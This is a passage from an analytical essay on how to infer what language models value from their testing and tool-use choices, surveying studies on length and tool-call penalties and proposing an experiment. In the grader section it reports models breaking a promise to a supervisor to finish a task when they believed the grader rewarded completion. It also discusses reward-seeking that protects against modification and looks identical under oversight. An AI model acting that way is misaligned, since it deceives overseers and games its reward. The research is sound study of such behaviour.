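Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, or 30% of the reward for a right answer. Below the target, each extra token raises the reward, so the cost of reasoning is negative. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the formula encourages the model to reach the target even when fewer tokens would be enough. Long reasoning on an easy problem therefore doesn't show that the stakes are high.

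They trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as a maximum. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a right answer earned

0.5 + α × (target length − actual length),

limited to between 0 and 1, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Here length scales the reward for a right answer instead of subtracting from the total. The stakes therefore cancel out, as with the discounts for inspecting boxes, and even a perfectly trained L1-Max would reveal nothing about them through how long it reasoned.

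After this training, average lengths were within about 3% of the target on maths problems and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. Models without such training follow stated limits much more loosely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that an explicit token budget doesn't reliably limit reasoning. An analyst therefore can't assume that a number in the prompt acts as a cost.

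Researchers have since developed similar penalties for tool calls. Ye and colleagues first examined 221 runs by two Qwen models and found that 68% of the tool calls were removable, according to a model that judged them in hindsight. They partly blame training that rewards only the final answer. If calls carry no penalty, heavy calling is optimal whenever the stakes are positive, however small.

Their own reward multiplies the value of the result by a factor that falls as the agent uses more calls relative to the task's budget. They set each budget before training by having another model reduce a successful run to its essential steps. Near the budget, the penalty for one more call is inversely proportional to the budget, so it is about 3.3 times as large on a task with a budget of 3 as on one with a budget of 10. If training works as intended, the model will make more calls on harder tasks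 even if its stakes are the same. A "low" or "high" tag in the prompt also changes the penalty, so a single model can behave as though it faced two different penalties.

Other penalties imply different costs. *Translate-R1* (2026) tested several schemes, including a fixed penalty for every call. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes the model only when it makes more than 1.5 times the necessary number of calls, so a task that needs four calls allows six. A method called OTC compares the number of calls with the fewest in any of the model's own successful attempts, a standard that shifts as the model learns.

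Even an analyst who knows the exact penalty may not know what the model learned from it. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether rather than use them when they help. Ye and colleagues saw their largest baseline model drift towards making no calls. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and if none of them uses a tool, the comparison can't show that a call would have helped. The model may then avoid calls that would have raised its reward.

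A bonus for using tools can also affect a model's behavior after the bonus ends. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first stage of training rewarded tool use and the second rewarded only right answers. The model still made about three to five tool calls per problem in the second stage, while a model that had skipped the first stage made about one. Someone who knew only about the second reward could easily overestimate the utility that the model trained in both stages assigned to a right answer.

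### A preference or a constraint?

A model that has learned to be brief might prefer brevity, or it might be unable to make good use of more reasoning. The theory can represent the second case by giving longer reasoning an infinite cost, but high enough stakes would lead the model to reason for longer only in the first case.

The first L1 model behaved more as if it were under a constraint. Its training reward made running 1,000 tokens over the target worthwhile if that raised the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. Yet Aggarwal and Welleck report that the model used the same number of tokens regardless of a problem's difficulty. L1-Max adjusted its token use to difficulty, so it behaved more like an agent with a cost.

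In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on maths problems with a length limit but no explicit penalty per token. An answer that hit the limit before finishing earned no reward. They then tested the models on competition problems with much higher limits.

| Model | Training limit (tokens) | Change in accuracy at that limit | Highest test limit (tokens) | Change in accuracy at highest limit | Average length at highest limit, before and after training |
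|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | +34.8 points | 64k | −30.2 points | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | +14.8 points | 16k | −20.6 points | 6,850 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | +12.6 points | 16k | −13.1 points | 6,110 → 1,970 |

The models kept giving short answers after the limit rose, and they became less accurate than the original models. Neither the stakes nor the price of a token had changed, but an analyst who saw only the test could conclude that the models had little at stake or found reasoning costly.

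To test whether the Qwen model was merely stopping early, the researchers deleted its answers, inserted the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average, but its accuracy on the competition problems with the 64k limit did not improve. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop. This favours a constraint over a preference as the explanation for the shorter reasoning, though not decisively, because the extra tokens closed only about a tenth of the gap in length. A model with a strong tendency to wrap up might have done so again after each interruption.

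They also trained the original model to imitate its own successful answers. Training on answers that had ended naturally within 4k tokens did not reduce accuracy at the highest limit, which was 83% compared with 79% before. Training on reasoning that the researchers had cut off at 4k tokens reduced it to 40%. Neither version rewarded or penalised length. Behaviour that looks like a response to a cost can therefore arise without any cost in the training objective.

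A direct test would change only the value of a right answer and keep the prompt and the available tokens the same. If the model reasoned longer and became more accurate, the limit would look more like a preference. If it did not, the analyst would still have to rule out that the model was ignoring the stated value.

### Whether models track what they spend

To weigh an inspection against its cost, a model needs some information about that cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to forecast their own token use on 500 software repairs. Each model could explore the code and run preliminary commands before forecasting. The researchers compared three forecasts for each repair with the model's actual token use over four runs.

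The correlation between forecast and actual resource use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use. Two of the Claude models used more than twice as many resources on forecasting as on the repair. Forecasting is difficult partly because resource use varies randomly between runs. When the same model attempted the same repair four times, the run that used the most resources used about twice as many on average as the run that used the least, and the largest difference was about 30-fold.

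These results show that the models had a poor idea of their total spending, but an agent could still weigh the next test against its cost without knowing how many tests it will run. Other findings from the same study suggest that the agents often didn't do this well. Expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, and accuracy stopped rising beyond a moderate level of spending. The models also used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. That could be sensible persistence on hard problems, but Bai and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't recognize which repairs they were unable to make.

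Even a model that knew the listed price per token could misjudge the bill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared listed prices with actual bills for eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher ($643 compared with $527). Leaving out the charge for thinking tokens reduced the number of these reversals by 70%. In the paper's revised version, which uses 12 sets of tasks and includes agents, 32% of comparisons were reversals.

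The size of these reversals partly depends on the settings. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that each model ran at only one reasoning setting. In the most extreme case, a 28-fold difference, the model that cost less to run was Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking turned off. But settings can't explain why the bill varies when the same model answers the same question. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of a set of competition problems. On average, the run with the most thinking tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and the largest gap was 9.7 times.

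The choice of unit can also change a comparison between models. On one problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash generated about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2, but its answer cost only 2.5 times as much. An analyst who counted tokens would infer a much larger difference in willingness to spend than one who counted dollars. Neither figure is evidence about stakes unless the models' behaviour responds to that unit.

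Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, offer more favourable evidence. They gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle had between 3 and 16 variables, two of which determined an outcome according to a stated logical rule. The models had to identify the pair from a series of trials. They could check every pair against the trials, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate pairs that didn't fit.

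As the number of variables grew, the models switched from checking pairs to elimination. They switched less for rules where each trial eliminates few pairs, and the Qwen models almost never used elimination for those rules. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also grew longer with more variables and more trials. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models balanced effort against accuracy even though they had not been explicitly rewarded for saving computation.

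The change of strategy is the more interesting result, because longer reasoning on larger puzzles needs no such balancing. A sorting program also takes longer on longer lists, which isn't evidence that it values sorting them more. But the experiment varied neither the reward for a right answer nor the penalty for each token, so it can't show that the models were weighing one against the other. They may have learned which method suits which puzzle. Hu and colleagues also suggest that length might reflect limits on how well the models keep track of intermediate results. Even without an explicit reward for brevity, training could still have discouraged long reasoning, since Zavidnyi and colleagues note that this kind of training usually limits length.

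### Inferring the cost instead

An analyst can infer a pseudo-cost from the choices instead of assuming the cost, but only if the analyst already knows the utility.

One solution is to measure the stakes, meaning how much more the agent values success than failure, in a choice that involves no inspection. Suppose the agent has to commit one of two fixes with known chances of being right, and the less reliable one earns a bonus. If the agent will accept at most a drop of 20 percentage points in the chance of success for a bonus of 1 point, its stakes are 5 points. A perfect check is then worth 1.5 points when the chance of error is 30%. If the agent buys that check at listed prices up to 3 points, the analyst can conclude that it gives the price half its stated weight.

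This conclusion assumes that the stakes are the same in both choices and that the agent takes the bonus at face value. If the agent gave every point half its stated weight, both choices would imply stakes of 10 points. That would be the right exchange rate between points and correct fixes, but the analyst would not know how much the agent cared about either.

The analyst also has to know whether the cost of inspecting subtracts from the agent's utility or scales it down, and whether a cost measured in one task applies in the next. The second assumption is especially doubtful for models trained with task-specific budgets or effort tags. To test the method, a developer could train copies of a model with different known penalties per tool call and check whether the inferred costs rose in proportion, much as Buchanan and Foster did for risk aversion. If they did not, either the method is at fault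 or the models did not learn to weigh the penalties against the benefits of calling a tool.

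## Telling a choice from a trained habit

Suppose a coding agent runs a test before it commits a fix to a payment system, but changes a help page without testing. It may be weighing the benefit of a test against the effort it takes. Five other explanations would also fit the log. Training may have taught the agent to test whenever it sees payment code. The payment bug may look harder. The user may have written that payments matter. The agent may expect its grader, the process that scores its work, to reward testing. Or the agent may seek information for its own sake, and there is more to learn about the payment system.

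The explanations differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes the conditions one at a time.

| Explanation | Higher stakes | Higher price | More certain prior | More accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing value against cost | Tests more, if the test can change the action | Tests less | Tests less | Tests more |
| Fixed routine | No change | No change | No change | No change |
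| Apparent difficulty | No change | No change | Tests less, because the answer looks more obvious | No change |
| Obedience to stated stakes | Tests more, even if the test is useless | No change, unless the prompt says to economise | No change | No change |
| Pleasing a grader that awards the stated points | Same as weighing | Same as weighing | Same as weighing | Same as weighing |
| Pleasing a grader that rewards any check | No change | No change | No change | No change |
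| Information for its own sake | No change | Tests less | Tests less, but still buys some useless tests | Tests more |

### Evidence for the rival explanations

Fixed routines are common. The model that Ding and colleagues trained without priors ran a unit test first whatever the penalties were. Fine-tuning can also create a routine. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on spatial problems that combine maps with street-level images. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for longer on harder problems. Fine-tuning made the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B more accurate, but the fine-tuned versions reasoned for about the same length on every problem.

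A routine can also depend on elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents kept querying a failing search tool, compared agents at the same step of a task so that elapsed time could not explain any difference. Some agents had judged every result so far useless, while others had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that responds to mounting evidence against the tool should stop more often after an unbroken run of useless results. With the basic prompt, all four open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often after such a run. Some of that gap could come from agents answering because they had already found something useful. But when the researchers separated that effect from the effect of repeated useless results in the three smaller models, each further useless result still barely changed the chance of stopping.

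When the prompt stated the limit on actions and the tool kept failing, Qwen3-8B mostly answered on its last allowed action. This would not have been visible from success rates alone, because the model succeeded on 46.4% of questions with the stated limit and on 47.4% when the surrounding program forced it to answer after five useless results in a row.

Nearly all models reason longer on harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. This may be a trained habit. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of reasoning tracked difficulty to some extent on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure. Comparing how much a model inspects on hard and easy tasks therefore reveals little about how it responds to stakes.

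Simply naming stakes in a prompt often has no effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering models a tip or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their performance on difficult benchmarks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had ranked highly. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices on average. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

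| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. An appeal for effort improved the same kinds of work, so the models were not already doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman answer that harmful outcomes in the same part of the prompt did lower quality. That answer is only partly convincing, since harmful text could trigger trained caution in a model that didn't believe the outcome would happen.

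The previous section suggested measuring an agent's stakes in a choice that doesn't involve inspection, then applying them to one that does. These results make that risky, because a utility that predicts one kind of choice may have no influence on effort. A model's failure to respond to stakes can also mislead. *Do LLMs have desires*, a summary of the same study, reports that a strongly worded appeal for effort did not raise scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding. Such tasks can't show whether a model cares about the outcome, because it performs the same whatever the prompt offers.

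Yin's agents sometimes inspected a key whose condition they already knew, and *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites a finding that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision. Either habit or curiosity could explain this behaviour. An experimenter can separate the two by offering some tests that give no information and others that change the agent's beliefs but not its best action.

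### Beliefs about the grader

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its user wants whenever the grader and user agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. Two copies of the same model were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded with what the leadership demanded.

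Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that contained no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

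The design needs opposing beliefs because, in preliminary experiments where Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about only one party, the models inferred that other parties agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, an agent that learns only that graders like tests may run more of them because it infers that users like tests too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable because models sometimes recognise the statement as a test and side with the user, expecting a grader to reward that.

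Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader instead. Models also don't always recall the documents during complex tasks, so finding no difference between the copies is weak evidence that the grader doesn't matter.

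For inspection, one copy of the model could learn that graders reward thorough testing while users prefer quick fixes, and the other copy could learn the reverse. If the first copy ran useless tests more often than the second, then part of what it gave up to run them would be for the grader's approval.

### Whose utility the choices reveal

An agent can weigh benefits against drawbacks perfectly without showing whose utility it is maximising. If a developer gives 10 points for each correct fix and deducts 1 point for each test, successful training produces an agent whose choices fit those values. An analyst who infers the values from the agent's choices has recovered the developer's reward. Coherence can also come from training. Andrews cites several studies in which further training made models' probabilities more coherent.

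A utility can be the model's own even if it came from training. People's preferences also have origins, and economists still attribute those preferences to them. For prediction, it matters more whether the utility still fits the model's choices in conditions that training didn't cover. An agent with a stored rule, such as "test whenever the price is below 5", might seem to weigh the price of a test against its value throughout its training range. If the stakes were ten times as high, the test would be worth buying at higher prices, but the rule would still reject it at any price of 5 or more.

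Sometimes the weighing happens outside the model. Dong and colleagues add their question-asking procedure at run time, so the pattern of questions partly reflects the procedure's design. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, when the surrounding program forced models to answer after five useless results, every model's stopping tracked the evidence, and the contrast that had been negative rose to at least 33 percentage points. Someone who read only the logs could easily mistake the program's stopping rule for the models' own.

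An agent that buys tests according to payoffs given in the prompt may just be doing the arithmetic the user asked for. Yamin and colleagues found that stating the costs of errors usually shifted a model's choices in the direction those costs implied, so the utility inferred from the choices is at least partly the prompt writer's.

Changing the prompt can also shift the inferred utility, even when the payoffs stay the same. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on a dictator game, in which one player offers another a share of a pot. The first player keeps everything if the other refuses, so offering nothing earns the most money. Most models offered close to half. When the prompt instead described a currency trader deciding how large a discount to offer a buyer, offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The model's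 role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when advising the first player, but offered about 44% when playing that role itself.

A utility over money alone can't explain these changes. One that includes fairness might, because sharing a pot with another player raises a question of fairness and trading with an institution doesn't. But the models' reasoning shows that many recognised the game from the academic literature, and Cook and colleagues think the disguise worked partly by steering them away from what they had read.

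Fitting a utility to each version would not show which cause is right. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their utility function can rationalise essentially any behaviour in the dictator game. In their more demanding job-search task, nearly all the models sometimes accepted a job that paid less than their unemployment benefit.

An analyst who estimates stakes from a model's choices in a debugging task should repeat the estimate with the same numbers in a different story. The estimated utility is more likely to be the model's own if the two estimates agree than if they differ.

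### What a query shows about an agent's goals

Inspection choices can be good evidence about which facts an action depends on. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which an agent helps a person make a plan that depends partly on facts only that person knows. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. A good agent asks only about the few facts that matter.

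An agent may ask a question out of habit and ignore the reply, so asking alone does not show that its action depends on the fact it asked about. The analyst can check by changing the person's answer while keeping everything else the same. If the plan changes with the answer, the agent's action depends on that fact.

The dependence is still little evidence of the agent's final goal, meaning what it values for its own sake. An agent that wanted to leave a bug in place would need to know the bug's location just as much as one that wanted to fix it, so that it could commit the useless fix. With the same stakes and prior, both would give up the same amount to run the same test. We could tell them apart by their final actions, but even the right fix is compatible with many goals, such as working software, the user's approval or a high score.

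Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Both kinds of model behave the same way while someone is overseeing them.

An analyst can learn more by offering an agent facts that matter to one goal but not to another. Suppose a quick fix will fail on very large files. An agent that cares only about its score should spend effort finding out whether the grader's tests include such files, but none finding out whether any user has them. An agent that cares only about the user should do the opposite. Even this would not show whether an agent values a high score for its own sake or for what it brings.

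### An experiment that separates the explanations

The following design uses the coding agent's familiar choice between a parser fix and a cache fix. Each trial is a new conversation about a simulated bug. The agent sees symptoms that either fault would produce but not the code, so it cannot locate the bug by reasoning. It may buy one test before it commits a fix. A program plants the bug at random according to the stated prior and generates a test result with the stated accuracy.

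The experimenter varies four things:

- stakes of 10 or 40 points for a right fix, with nothing for a wrong one
- a price of 0.5, 2, 5 or 8 points for the test
- a prior of 0.7 or 0.85 for the likelier location
- a test that is right 50%, 80% or 100% of the time

Crossing them gives 48 combinations, or cells. The table shows what the test is worth in each case.

| Prior | Test accuracy | Value with stakes of 10 | Value with stakes of 40 |
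|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 3 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 1.5 | 6 |

The design contains two placebos, tests that can't change the best action. The 50% test gives no information. The 80% test becomes a placebo when the prior is 0.85, as in the first section's example, but it still reduces entropy by about 62% as much as it does at a prior of 0.7. A curious agent should therefore keep buying it at low prices, while an agent that weighs value against cost should stop.

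Every prompt lists all the possible stakes, prices, priors and accuracies, and uses four letters to indicate which ones apply, as with the lettered rewards suggested earlier. The letters are reshuffled between trials. The more likely location, the order of the two fixes and the test's position in the tool menu also vary at random, because Yin found that menu position alone could change how often a model inspected. The effort setting stays the same throughout. A separate set of trials uses longer and more confusing bug reports with the same numbers, to measure directly how the model responds to apparent difficulty.

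For each trial, the experimenter records the bug's true location, whether the agent bought the test, what the test showed and which fix the agent committed. Recording the true location also helps check the design. If the agent is right more often than the prior allows in trials where it didn't buy the test, the prompt must contain clues to the location.

The price of 8 should lie outside the range used in training. A developer can ensure this by training the agent only on prices up to 5. An outside researcher usually can't know the training range and can only use unusual amounts and units.

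### Fitting some choices and predicting the others

Let S be the stakes, c the price, p the prior and q the test's accuracy. The weighing explanation implies that the agent buys the test when

S × (q − p) > w × c + d,

where the left side counts as zero if q is below p. The weight w measures how much a point of price matters to the agent relative to a point of stakes, and d allows for a fixed drawback such as delay. A noise term lets the agent make occasional mistakes, mostly when the two sides are close.

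The analyst estimates w, d and the noise from the 24 cells with prices of 0.5 and 5, then predicts the 24 cells with prices of 2 and 8. If the agent takes every number at face value, it will buy every test with a positive value at a price of 0.5, and only the tests worth 6 and 12 at a price of 5. The minimum value it requires before buying a test must therefore lie between 0 and 1 at the lower price and between 4 and 6 at the higher one. Because this minimum rises linearly with the price, it must lie between 6 and 10 at a price of 8, so the agent should buy only the test worth 12. By the same reasoning, its choices determine every prediction at a price of 2 except the one for the test worth 1.5.

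A pass should require more than accurate predictions. It should also require a high purchase rate, say at least 80%, wherever the weighing explanation predicts a purchase, and a rate of at most 20% wherever it predicts a refusal. Without these thresholds, an agent that buys the test in a random half of all trials could pass, because the fitted noise will be large and the model will correctly predict a rate of 50% everywhere. An agent that always buys could also pass, because the model can predict its purchases with w at zero and a strongly negative d.

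The analyst also has to score purchases and refusals separately. An agent that took every number at face value would buy a test in only 5 of the 24 withheld cells, so an agent that never bought one would match it in the other 19, or 79%. A simple rule of buying only perfect tests would match 4 of the 5 purchases and 15 of the 19 refusals. That is close enough to pass a lenient check, so the five cells where the rule and the first agent differ deserve particular attention.

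Before testing a real model, the analyst can run simulated agents through the same analysis: one that chooses at random, one that never buys, one that always buys, one that looks only at the price and one that buys only perfect tests. If any of them passes more than occasionally, a real model's pass would mean little. A fixed routine will also almost always pass NIAC if the analyst requires only that there be no significant violation. Andrews similarly notes that the budget experiments by Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer problems could be more demanding.

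### How many trials

Purchases are visible, but the analyst also needs to know whether the agent uses what it buys. At a prior of 0.7, an agent that never tests can be right 70% of the time. If it buys the 80% test in half of the trials and follows the result, it will be right 75% of the time. To detect that difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each cell needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 trials.

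The 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the chance of detecting a real difference. The products in the second bracket measure how much each accuracy varies by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The full experiment would take 60,000 short trials, which is practical for a language model but not for a person. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take roughly four times as many. Comparing purchase rates takes far fewer trials because the predicted differences are larger. Distinguishing 40% from 60% takes about 94 trials per cell.

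These figures assume independent trials. Running one bug report 1,250 times would measure the model's response to that report precisely but give little information about its response to others, so the experimenter needs many different reports and should use the same ones in every cell. Testing many differences at once requires a stricter threshold for each, and therefore more trials.

### Three possible results

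The purchase rates below are invented. They cover 6 of the 48 cells.

| Stakes | Price | Prior | Test accuracy | Value of test | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 80% | 1 | 94% | 22% | 6% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.7 | 80% | 4 | 95% | 71% | 92% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.85 | 80% | 0 | 93% | 70% | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.7 | 50% | 0 | 94% | 69% | 3% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.7 | 80% | 4 | 95% | 70% | 7% |
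| 40 | 8 | 0.7 | 100% | 12 | 94% | 72% | 90% |

In result A, the agent buys almost every test. Its purchases don't change with the stakes, which rules out obedience to stated stakes, or with the prior, which counts against apparent difficulty as the cause. It buys coin tosses as readily as real tests, so curiosity can't explain its purchases. Weighing is also ruled out, unless the agent doesn't care about the points, in which case it would be indifferent and any purchase rate would fit. The remaining explanations are a fixed routine and a wish to please a grader that rewards checking. Comparing the two copies with opposing beliefs about graders and users could help separate these, because a routine should produce the same purchases in both. The agent's final fixes would also show whether it uses the test results. If it follows the coin toss, its accuracy will fall from 70% to 50%.

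In Result B, the agent buys the placebos about as often as the useful tests and ignores the price, which suggests that it isn't weighing. Its purchases more than triple when the stakes rise from 10 to 40, which rules out a fixed routine, apparent difficulty and curiosity as explanations. The best remaining explanation is that it has learned to check more when a prompt mentions a larger reward. It may also expect a grader to reward caution on important tasks. An analyst who varied only the stakes and included no placebos would probably have mistaken this behavior for weighing and reported an estimate of the agent's stakes.

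Result C fits the weighing explanation, including at the point deduction outside the training range. It rules out a fixed routine, apparent difficulty, curiosity and obedience to stated stakes as explanations. A model whose utility depends on pleasing a grader would produce the same numbers if it expected the grader to award the stated points, so the analyst would still need the two copies with opposing beliefs. The prompt may also be responsible. If it tells the agent to maximise its points, the experimenter should remove that instruction and rerun the trials. If the agent then stops distinguishing useful tests from useless ones, the instruction was supplying the utility. If its choices stay the same, the instruction was not needed, though the points still came from the prompt.
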